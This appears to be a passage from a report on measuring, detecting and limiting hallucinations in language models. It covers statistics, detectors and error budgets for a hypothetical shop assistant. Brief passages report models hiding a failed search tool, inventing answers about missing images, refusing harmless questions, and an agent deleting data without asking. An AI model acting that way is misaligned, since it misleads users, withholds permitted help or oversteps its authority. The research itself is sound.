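
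An answer counted as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main claims. It counted as accurate if it was correct and properly supported.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
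| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | Over 60% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% |

All three legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but none had a rate close to zero. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall rate, although Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers and about 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinated.

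The study shows why checking a citation requires reading the source. To explain their grading, Magesh and colleagues give the example of an answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*. The claim is true and the case is real, but *Miranda* is about the warnings police must give suspects before questioning them. In the test, Westlaw's tool made a similar error by attributing to the federal bankruptcy rules a statement they do not contain.

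A source can also support a claim that is no longer true. When asked how courts should review abortion laws, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. *Casey* does set out that standard, but the Supreme Court overruled the case in 2022.

The researchers chose many of the questions because they were difficult, so the rates do not measure how often lawyers receive false answers in everyday work. They ran the tests in 2024, and the companies have since changed their products. Newer models still cite real sources that do not support their claims, as the HalluHard results showed.

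### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

People graded every answer in the legal study, but most large tests rely on a language model, whose mistakes can make the hallucination rate too high or too low. Evaluators can correct for this if people label a sample of the same outputs. From that sample they calculate the judge's sensitivity, Se, which is the share of hallucinated outputs that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, which is the share of sound outputs that it accepts. If the true rate is θ, the judge will flag

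observed rate = θ · Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Rearranging this gives

θ = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of 1,000 claims. The true rate is 0.03/0.75, or 4%. The judge caught 32 of the 40 hallucinated claims and wrongly flagged 48 of the 960 sound ones, so more than half of its 80 flags were false alarms.

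When hallucinations are rare, the result depends heavily on the judge's specificity. In this example, a specificity of 0.97 would give a true rate of 6.5%, and one of 0.93 would give 1.4%. If the judge had flagged fewer than 5% of the claims, the formula would give a negative rate. That can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the judge behaves differently on the new text than on the human-labelled sample.

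Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges for FACTS Grounding against human labels on 320 responses. Their published scores imply that 252 were grounded and 68 were not.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chosen) | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 76% |
| GPT-5 (chosen) | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, older instructions | 10 of 68 | 3 of 252 | 81% |

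A judge that accepted every response would be 79% accurate, more accurate than either of the chosen judges. The researchers sensibly used a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses instead of accuracy. They also chose judges from two companies because models tend to favour their own outputs.

The two judges wrongly flag 22% of good responses on average, so a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78%, and GPT-5.2's score of 76% would be close to the maximum. If we ignore evasive responses, the formula gives a true rate of ungrounded responses of about 5% for GPT-5.2, compared with about 22% for a model that scores 70%. These estimates are rough because they assume that the judges make the same mistakes on newer models' responses, but they suggest that a score of 76% does not mean a quarter of the model's responses are unfaithful.

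### Research reports and the limits of expert labels

Some AI systems search the web and write long research reports, which can contain hundreds of technical claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) argue that checking these claims against the cited papers is not enough, because a paper may be outdated, disputed or chosen selectively. They built a test of whether the wider literature supports each of 621 sentences from 15 such reports. The table gives approximate figures, calculated from the published scores, for three checkers that all used GPT-4.1.

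| Checker | Unsupported sentences caught | Supported sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 80% | 41% |
| GPT-Researcher | 25% | 99% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 75% | 88% |

SAFE reads only search extracts and tends to reject a claim when the extracts don't settle it. GPT-Researcher, a program for writing research reports that the team adapted as a checker, often accepts a source as support when it only covers the same topic. If 10% of a report's sentences were unsupported, SAFE would flag about 61% of all the report's sentences, and GPT-Researcher would flag between 3% and 4%.

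DeepFact-Eval, the team's own program, reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about details. It costs $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350. Checking ten related claims together cuts the price to $0.21 each but lowers accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. The comparison probably favours DeepFact-Eval, because experts had revised some of the test's labels after seeing its arguments.

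The correction formula assumes that the human labels are right, which is doubtful for claims this difficult. Huang and colleagues gave specialists with doctoral-level training reports in their own fields. The reports included 143 sentences with known answers, 120 of which contained planted errors, such as a misattributed citation or a missing qualification. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, while someone who called every sentence unsupported would have scored 84%. They must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors.

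The specialists' accuracy rose sharply, to about 80%, after they first reviewed a program's verdict and evidence. They corrected their own mistake on 22.4% of the sentences and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 2.8%. After two more rounds with stronger programs, their accuracy reached 90.9%. For hard claims, evaluators therefore seem to get better labels when experts weigh competing evidence than when they search alone. But experts who have read a program's reasoning can't check that program independently, so their labels are less suitable for measuring its sensitivity and specificity.

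## Finding likely errors without a reference answer

Developers often have no answer key or source to check an answer against, but they can still look for signs that a model is guessing. An easy way is to ask the same question again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday in three attempts, so even someone who didn't know the birthday could tell that at least two were wrong.

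Repeating a question works because sampling is random. In the Braunschweig example, the model answers "Oker" only 35% of the time, so ten attempts would almost certainly produce several different rivers. If the probability were 98%, the model would usually answer "Oker" all ten times. In the smallest version of this check, Kalai and colleagues had models answer each SimpleQA question twice.

### Semantic entropy

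A program that compares only the wording would treat "1931" and "It opened in 1931" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this problem by comparing meanings:

1. The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. A second language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "1931" implies "in the 1930s", but the reverse is not true, so these go into separate groups.
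3. A program computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

If *P*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σᵢ *P*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ

The standard version of the method also weights each answer by its probability under the model, but the simpler version performed about as well. Suppose someone asks three models when the Tarnley footbridge opened.

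| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 (nine times), 1913 (once) | −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 1931 (four), 1913 (three), 1935 (two), 1920 (one) | −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 | 1.28 |
| Ten different years | ln 10 | 2.30 |

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of zero. A developer chooses a cut-off, perhaps 0.8, and has the system abstain or search for evidence when the entropy is higher. With that cut-off, the system would answer in the first case and abstain or search in the other two.

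Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. Their main measure was AUROC, which the molecule experiment also used. Here it is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Semantic entropy did clearly better than the alternatives, averaging 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from wording alone and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. But in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, semantic entropy still gave the right answer the higher uncertainty score.

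Longer texts need an extra step. To check biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split them into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. Widely varying answers suggested that the claim was doubtful. Simply generating each sentence again would not have worked, because one attempt might describe the person's family and the next their profession.

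Deciding which answers mean the same thing also takes judgement. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put the two versions in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely error, although a reader would probably have accepted either.

### Comparing detectors

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using the same answers for every method. The table shows average AUROC on question answering, as a percentage, for some of the methods. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's own tokens were, on average. SAPLMA and MIND are probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity.

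| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 63.0 | 68.5 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 66.0 | 62.5 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between answers | 69.8 | 73.7 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Perplexity | 71.2 | 76.0 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| SAPLMA | 76.0 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |
| MIND | 78.4 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 78.3 |

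Semantic entropy did much worse here than in its original test. It used five answers instead of ten, and the datasets included multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage. SelfCheckGPT used the same five answers and did better than semantic entropy on all four models, so the small number of samples can't be the whole explanation. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, also did better on all four.

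The probes led partly because of how the test was set up. SAPLMA was trained on labelled answers to questions from the same dataset, and a developer with a new product may not have such labels. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simple probe became less accurate when the new questions came from a different dataset. No method worked well on every task, and on summaries none of the 16 reached 70% with any of the four models.

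Repeated sampling also takes several times as much computation per question. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs only one answer and comes with statistical guarantees. It calculates the model's uncertainty at each token, then combines the average with the highest value. Across ten models and eight sets of questions, they found no statistically significant difference in performance between this method and those that need several answers.

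*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may repeat nearly the same answer even when they are uncertain, which makes semantic entropy misleadingly low. The paper proposes training models to give more varied answers.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe can flag a doubtful word while the model is still writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise invented names, dates, citations and similar details. For each token *i*, their simplest probe takes the numbers **h**ᵢ from one of the model's late layers and calculates

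*p*ᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*)

where **w** and *b* are numbers learned in training and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output is the estimated probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. The score for a whole name or date is the highest score of any of its tokens, because an error may lie in only one of them, such as the last digits of a year.

Like AlphaFold 3's pLDDT score, the probe has to learn from examples with known errors. Obeso and colleagues had models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label each detail as supported or not. These labels contain mistakes. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling system caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

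On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version that also trained small additions to the model's layers reached 0.90. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of correct details, this version caught 72% of the invented ones. In a set of answers with 1,000 details, 100 of them invented, it would therefore catch 72 invented details and wrongly flag 90 correct ones.

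The researchers also used a probe to stop the model mid-answer on SimpleQA. Without it, Llama attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping doubtful answers raised the share that was right, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for practical use.

Probes transfer surprisingly well between models. When a probe built on one model was tested on another model's text, its AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. A company without access to a commercial model's internals could therefore run that model's answers through an open model and probe the open model instead, at extra cost. Probes transferred less well from short answers to long ones. Those trained only on trivia questions scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes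 trained on long answers.

Some errors contain no invented detail for the probe to detect. For example, a model might credit the Tarnley footbridge to a real engineer who never worked on it. The bridge and the engineer both exist, and only the connection between them is false.

### Errors that survive rephrasing

Suppose a model has learned from a misprinted guidebook that the Tarnley footbridge opened in 1913 instead of 1931. When asked ten times, it answers "1913" every time, so the semantic entropy is zero. The entropy would also be zero for a model that correctly answered "1931" every time. Taking a hundred samples instead of ten would not distinguish the two models.

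Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed semantic entropy to find confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. This excludes errors that a model repeats because it learned them from its training data. In one example of confabulation, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct target and sometimes a similar, wrong one.

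The limit is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose every right answer is perfectly stable, and so is a share *f* of the wrong ones. A consistency check can at best rank all the unstable errors correctly, but it has to guess between a stable error and a right answer. Its highest possible AUROC is therefore

(1 − *f*) × 1 + *f* × 0.5 = 1 − *f*/2

If 40% of the errors are stable, no consistency check can score above 0.80.

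In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tried to measure how many errors are of this kind. They gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks and asked each question in 10 to 50 equivalent ways. Depending on the benchmark, they reordered the options, changed the worked examples in the prompt or paraphrased the text. A question's self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same answer. If nine of ten versions lead to one answer and the tenth leads to another, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With an eight-to-two split, it is 0.68.

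They call a question prompt-agnostic if its self-consistency is at least 0.8, and prompt-sensitive otherwise. A wrong answer to a prompt-agnostic question is a persistent error. They class all answers to prompt-sensitive questions as randomness, even correct ones, because a slightly different prompt could have produced a wrong answer.

A benchmark's average score can hide much of this variation. The next table shows two models' results on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions.

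| Model | Average accuracy | Questions whose answer changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% |

Both models' accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between prompts, but Llama 2 changed its answer to almost twice as many questions as the other model. Most models' errors on Med-HALT came largely from randomness, while most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, were persistent. The method may explain part of this difference, because the researchers shuffled the answer options in Med-HALT but only the worked examples in TruthfulQA.

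One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. The base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 both chose the antibiotic tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, instead of amoxicillin. When the researchers shuffled the options, the base model changed its answer, while the Instruct version still chose tetracycline. A doctor who repeated the question this way might notice the base model's error, but the Instruct version's consistency would make the wrong drug look more certain.

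On TruthfulQA, the same Instruct model persistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier. Other persistent "errors" are more debatable. The model lost a point for including Enrico Fermi among American winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics because he was born in Italy, although he became a US citizen.

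Ganesh and colleagues also tested four detectors on three of the benchmarks. They conclude that such methods "detect consistency, not correctness". For each model, they compared a detector's average score on right answers with its average on wrong ones, and did the same for prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers. The scores differed significantly by consistency in 11 of 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, but by correctness in only 6. None of those 6 was on TruthfulQA, where persistent errors dominate.

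The conclusion is therefore too strong for the other two benchmarks, where the detectors often found a difference between right and wrong answers. Also, none of the four detectors involves asking the question repeatedly. They use probabilities and internal activity from a single prompt, or the model's response when asked whether its answer is correct, so for repeated sampling the guidebook example is a better argument than this experiment.

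A probe trained on right and wrong answers could in principle catch persistent errors, if the model's internal activity differs between those errors and correct answers. If the model learned "1913" the same way it learned true dates, there may be no difference to detect. The dependable way to catch such errors is to compare the answer with an outside source.

### When one error makes the next look certain

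A model's earlier sentences can cause it to repeat an error across samples. Suppose it guesses that a footbridge opened in 1913 and then writes that the opening came a year before the First World War. If a tester resamples the second sentence with the first still in place, the model will keep naming the same war, even if the 1913 date is wrong.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect in four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in each run. A system with a fixed cut-off would therefore miss more of the later false claims, which were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858). The comparison covers only false claims, though. If true claims late in an answer also have lower entropy, a cut-off that falls as the answer goes on might catch some of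 the false claims that a fixed one misses.

The claim in the paper's summary that bigger models are less reliable is misleading. On one set of long answers, the average share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the largest. In the largest model, though, errors increased more steeply towards the end of an answer than they did in small models.

### The same questions every day

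Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests the consistency of chatbots that people use. According to its *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, an earlier trial found dozens of major errors when chatbots assessed false claims. The charity now puts the same questions to leading models every day and checks whether each model gives materially the same answer over time and across different wordings.

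Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from this project, appeared in October 2026 and covers ten weeks. Fact-checkers read the repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They also graded the answers for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. Answers were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

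Repeating a question can easily miss other faults described in the report, because a model could make the same mistake every day for ten weeks. Several models described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated information as current. The fact-checkers found these faults because they had written benchmark answers for comparison. They also need those answers to interpret a change, since a new figure may mean that the model has become less reliable or that the government has changed the figure.

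### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that can solve hard problems can also get easy ones right every time. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in a family differ only in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

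The strictest score is the probability of getting all 16 answers right in four tries at each question in a family. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Five right answers out of six give 5/15, so a single slip cuts the score for that question to a third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score.

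The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked lower, fell from 91.2% on a single try to 63.0% on the strict score, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

Some drop in scores is unavoidable when one failure in 16 makes the whole result count as a failure. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that because their failures were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time. Repeating a question could expose errors where the model was sometimes right, but where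 it was always wrong, repetition would expose the errors only if the six answers differed from one another.

Asking a different model does not always reveal an error. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions together produced 11 wrong answers. If the models also agree on the wrong answer, comparing them makes it look more trustworthy.

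These percentages don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, and about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions correctly. The test also needs an answer key, so it can measure how consistently a model is right but can't flag an error in a new answer.

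### What a filter on disagreement removes

Suppose the council asks a model ten times how to protect the Tarnley footbridge from rust and gets ten different suggestions. The semantic entropy is 2.30, the same as for ten different opening dates. At least nine of the dates would have to be wrong, but all ten suggestions could be good. A system that abstains whenever the entropy is above 0.8 would withhold all ten suggestions, but it would let the answer through if the model proposed a new coat of paint every time.

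Even for questions with one right answer, a model's most common answer can be wrong. In one example from Ganesh and colleagues, a model almost always gave 1992 as the year a bar owner retired. The researchers then added a search program, which found the right document for some paraphrases of the prompt but not for others. With that document, the model gave the correct year, 1989. Its self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45 because it was now sometimes right. A filter that flags disagreement would have been more likely to flag the model's answers with search than without it.

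Disagreement among a model's answers is a better reason to check an answer than to delete it. If a model names the valve as the cause of a boiler fault in only one of ten answers, that guess may still be worth a quick test, but a filter that kept only the majority answer would discard it.

Developers can also limit the check to statements of fact. "Had rust weakened the cables?" should get the same answer every time, so if the answer changes, that is a good reason to reread the newspaper. Answers to "What could the council do about it?" should vary, and the council is better off collecting all ten suggestions and asking an engineer which would work.

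## Setting an error limit for a deployed system and testing it

Suppose an online camping shop wants a language model to work as a customer-service assistant, answering questions about refunds and suggesting products. The assistant must repeat the shop's refund rules exactly, without inventing any, but it may guess which boots a customer would like if it presents the guess as a suggestion.

In this hypothetical example, the shop refunds unused goods returned within 30 days, and refunds take five working days. It exchanges sale items but doesn't refund them. The team has to turn "no invention" into a limit it can test, and keep testing because the model, the products and the policy will all change.

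### Listing the uses and grading the errors

The team starts by writing down what the assistant is for. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers also list specific uses they do not intend. Customers will ask this assistant whether a gas stove is safe in a tent, even if nobody planned for the question.

The team then grades possible errors by the harm they could do and sets a limit for each grade.

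| Grade | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: someone could be hurt | "You can use this stove in a closed tent." | 1 in 100,000 answers |
| Major: someone could lose money | "You can return sale items for a refund." | 0.1% of refund answers |
| Minor: an inconvenience | "Refunds take three working days." | 1% of refund answers |
| Wrong guess, labelled as a guess | "These boots might suit you", but they don't | None, though the team tracks sales and returns |

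The limits depend on the benefit of a right answer and the loss from a wrong one, as in the rule for deciding when a guess is worth having. A limit of 0.1% allows 1,000 major errors in a million refund answers. If each error cost the shop £40, the total would be £40,000.

A label covers only the guess. "These boots might suit you because they are waterproof" also contains a factual claim, which the team should check against the catalogue.

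Grading errors separately by severity matters because a single error rate doesn't show how serious the errors are. In tests of GPT-5 on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing, OpenAI found that 4.5% of the reasoning version's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. Responses averaged about 7.5 claims, so if the wrong claims were spread at random, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. Most of the wrong claims were therefore minor, or several tended to occur in the same response.

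Some teams grade by what users would object to. OpenAI used a scale from 0 to 4 for coding agents when it tested GPT-5.6. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The camping shop would need a similar grade if its assistant could also cancel orders.

### Severity grades in clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues (2025) give one of the most detailed published examples of severity grading in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. They tested 18 versions of a system that writes clinical notes from consultation transcripts. Doctors checked the notes sentence by sentence and graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

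| Error | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in the note | 12,999 | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omission from the transcript | 49,590 | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

The 1.47% rate is per sentence. Across the 450 notes those sentences came from, there was about one major hallucination for every five notes. These figures combine all 18 versions, including some that did badly, so they don't describe a finished product. The team used the results to improve its prompts, and reports that the best versions made fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by people.

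The camping shop's team should also grade an answer as a major error if it gives the 30-day rule but leaves out the exception for sale items. Such an answer contains no false sentence, but it could persuade a customer to buy a tent that the shop won't refund.

Few medical studies go this far. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* is a partial exception. It reports a three-point harm scale for advice on treating strokes, and hallucination rates of 33.6% for single models and 20.6% for a system that combined several models.

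People make mistakes too, so a team needs to know how often its staff make them. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers gave physicians' notes the top mark for correctness in 91% of ratings and the model's notes in 65%. The camping shop could grade a sample of its staff's past replies in the same way.

### Real questions and trick questions

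The team needs two sets of test questions. One is a random sample of questions that customers have really asked, with personal details removed, and it estimates how often the assistant will fail in use. The other consists of questions chosen because they are likely to cause errors:

- a false premise, such as "Since you refund sale items, where do I send this tent?"
- a question the policy doesn't answer, such as what happens to a gift bought with a voucher
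- a demand for a short answer, such as "Just say yes or no"
- a question asked while the program that looks up the policy is out of order

AI companies run similar tests. They publish reports about new models, called system cards, and one of Anthropic's recent cards lists separate tests for factual hallucinations in English and other languages, for false premises and for hallucinations about the input. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists hallucination as a general limitation and reports scores on factual benchmarks, including the FACTS tests.

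OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model needs web search but the search tool doesn't work. A response fails if it doesn't disclose the tool failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting.

Strict formats can cause errors too. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was more willing than earlier models to invent answers about images that were missing from the prompt. This happened partly because some prompts demanded a strict format, such as only a whole number, and the model followed it instead of saying that it had no image. A shop that makes its assistant choose between "refund" and "no refund" creates the same problem, and could solve it by adding the option "ask a colleague".

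Past complaints are another source of difficult questions. OpenAI tests its models on ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error. It counts how many new responses contain any error and how many repeat the reported one. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, but warns that these error rates are much higher than those in ordinary use. Because difficult questions raise the error rate, the camping shop shouldn't combine its two sets into one percentage.

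Testing on questions that the old version got wrong also favours the new one, because sampling is random and the old version would get some of them right on a second attempt. The team should therefore rerun both versions before crediting the new one with an improvement.

### How many clean answers are enough

Suppose the assistant answers *n* randomly chosen refund questions without a major error. If its true error rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

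*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean answers, the team can claim a rate under 1%, and with 3,000 it can claim a rate under 0.1%. No number of clean answers can show that the rate is zero, so the team can make "no invention" a rule for the assistant, but testing can't confirm that the assistant always follows it.

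*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, mentions one that found no invented content in a model's answers to 60 questions from carers. That result is still compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. Only one other study in the review measured hallucinations or errors.

Any failure raises the number of answers needed.

| Major errors found | Answers needed for "under 1%" | Answers needed for "under 0.1%" |
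|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Two errors in 600 answers is an observed error rate of 0.33%, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 1.05%, so the assistant narrowly fails to meet a 1% limit.

A good assistant can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true rate of major errors is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 answers without one. The team can reject fewer good versions by using a larger test that allows a few errors. It should set the number of questions and the number of errors allowed before testing, since a team that keeps adding questions until the result looks good will pass some bad versions.

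This method is impractical for errors graded severe, because testing a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 error-free answers to questions about using stoves in tents. It is easier to stop the model from answering safety questions, by having a program recognise them and show the manufacturer's instructions instead. The team then has to test how often the program misses a safety question.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If a team tests three thousand rewordings of ten questions, its effective sample size is closer to ten than to three thousand, because an assistant that misunderstands a question will probably fail on most rewordings of it.

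### Who checks 3,000 answers

At two minutes each, 3,000 answers would take one person 100 hours to read. The team could have a language model judge them first, but even a judge that wrongly flags only 1% of good answers will flag about 30 of them. An assistant exactly at the 0.1% limit makes only about three major errors in 3,000 answers, so most of the flags would be wrong, and people should read every flagged answer.

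They should also label a random sample of all the answers, including known errors planted among them, to estimate how many errors the judge misses. If the judge catches 80% of errors, a test in which people confirm no errors needs 3,750 answers instead of 3,000 to support the claim that the error rate is under 0.1%.

Many teams do less than this. LangChain, which sells software for building and testing AI agents, surveyed about 1,300 people in late 2025. About half said their organisation ran tests on prepared questions, and 37% said it evaluated live traffic. The true shares may be lower, because the respondents chose to take part and many probably had an interest in such tools.

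### Withholding doubtful claims

If the assistant exceeds its error limit, the team can have it show fewer of its statements. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of reports on stroke operations, found hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. It suggests giving every generated statement a confidence score and suppressing those below a threshold. Teams can use conformal methods to choose the threshold so that the remaining errors meet a target.

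Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) apply the idea to single claims in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. People check every claim in *n* past answers, and a program gives each claim a confidence score.
2. For each answer, the team records *r*, the highest score of any false claim. If a filter removes all claims that score *r* or less, only true ones remain.
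3. The team sorts the *n* values of *r* from lowest to highest. For a target error rate α, it takes the value in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In each new answer, the program removes every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

With 999 checked answers and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th value. A new answer's *r* is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions among the old values, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000. The filtered answer therefore contains a false claim at most 1% of the time. This holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but with poor scores the filter will remove many true claims.

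The team needs more checked answers to meet a stricter target. For 0.1%, it needs at least 999, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest *r* in the set. With fewer, the only way to guarantee the target is to withhold everything. Mohri and Hashimoto kept most of the models' output in their experiments, but they aimed for only 80% to 90% of answers to have no false claims, far below what the shop wants for refunds.

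Other versions withhold the whole answer, as in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2024). This may suit refund questions better, because a filter that removes only the sentence about sale items leaves a 30-day rule that is true but misleading. The team could also treat a rule and its exceptions as one claim.

The guarantee applies to the average over all questions. If a tenth of the questions are about sale items, the filter could let a false claim through in 10% of the answers about them and in none of the others, and still meet a 1% target. A team that cares about sale items should choose a separate threshold for them.

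The most important assumption is that future questions and answers resemble the checked ones. Suppose the shop shortens its return period to 14 days, but the old policy stays in the search index. The assistant will say "30 days" with the same high score as before, and the filter will let it through. The 3/*n* rule depends on the same assumption.

Even a very large set of old conversations may not resemble current ones. OpenAI had five of its models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. It expected that these conversations might not reveal the same failures as current traffic, because people had volunteered to share them and chatbot use has since changed.

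### Testing again after every change

A new model, a reworded prompt or an updated product list can cause new errors, so the team reruns its tests after each change. When the shop's policy changes, the team also has to update the answer key, or the test will mark correct answers as wrong.

The testing software can also have faults. OpenAI corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publication because the original run had used the wrong settings.

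Repeated tests make a lucky pass more likely. An assistant with a true major error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of answering 3,000 questions without a major error. If the team tests 20 such versions, each on new questions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the questions is worse, because the team will gradually adapt the prompt to them. The team should hold back some questions for a final test before release.

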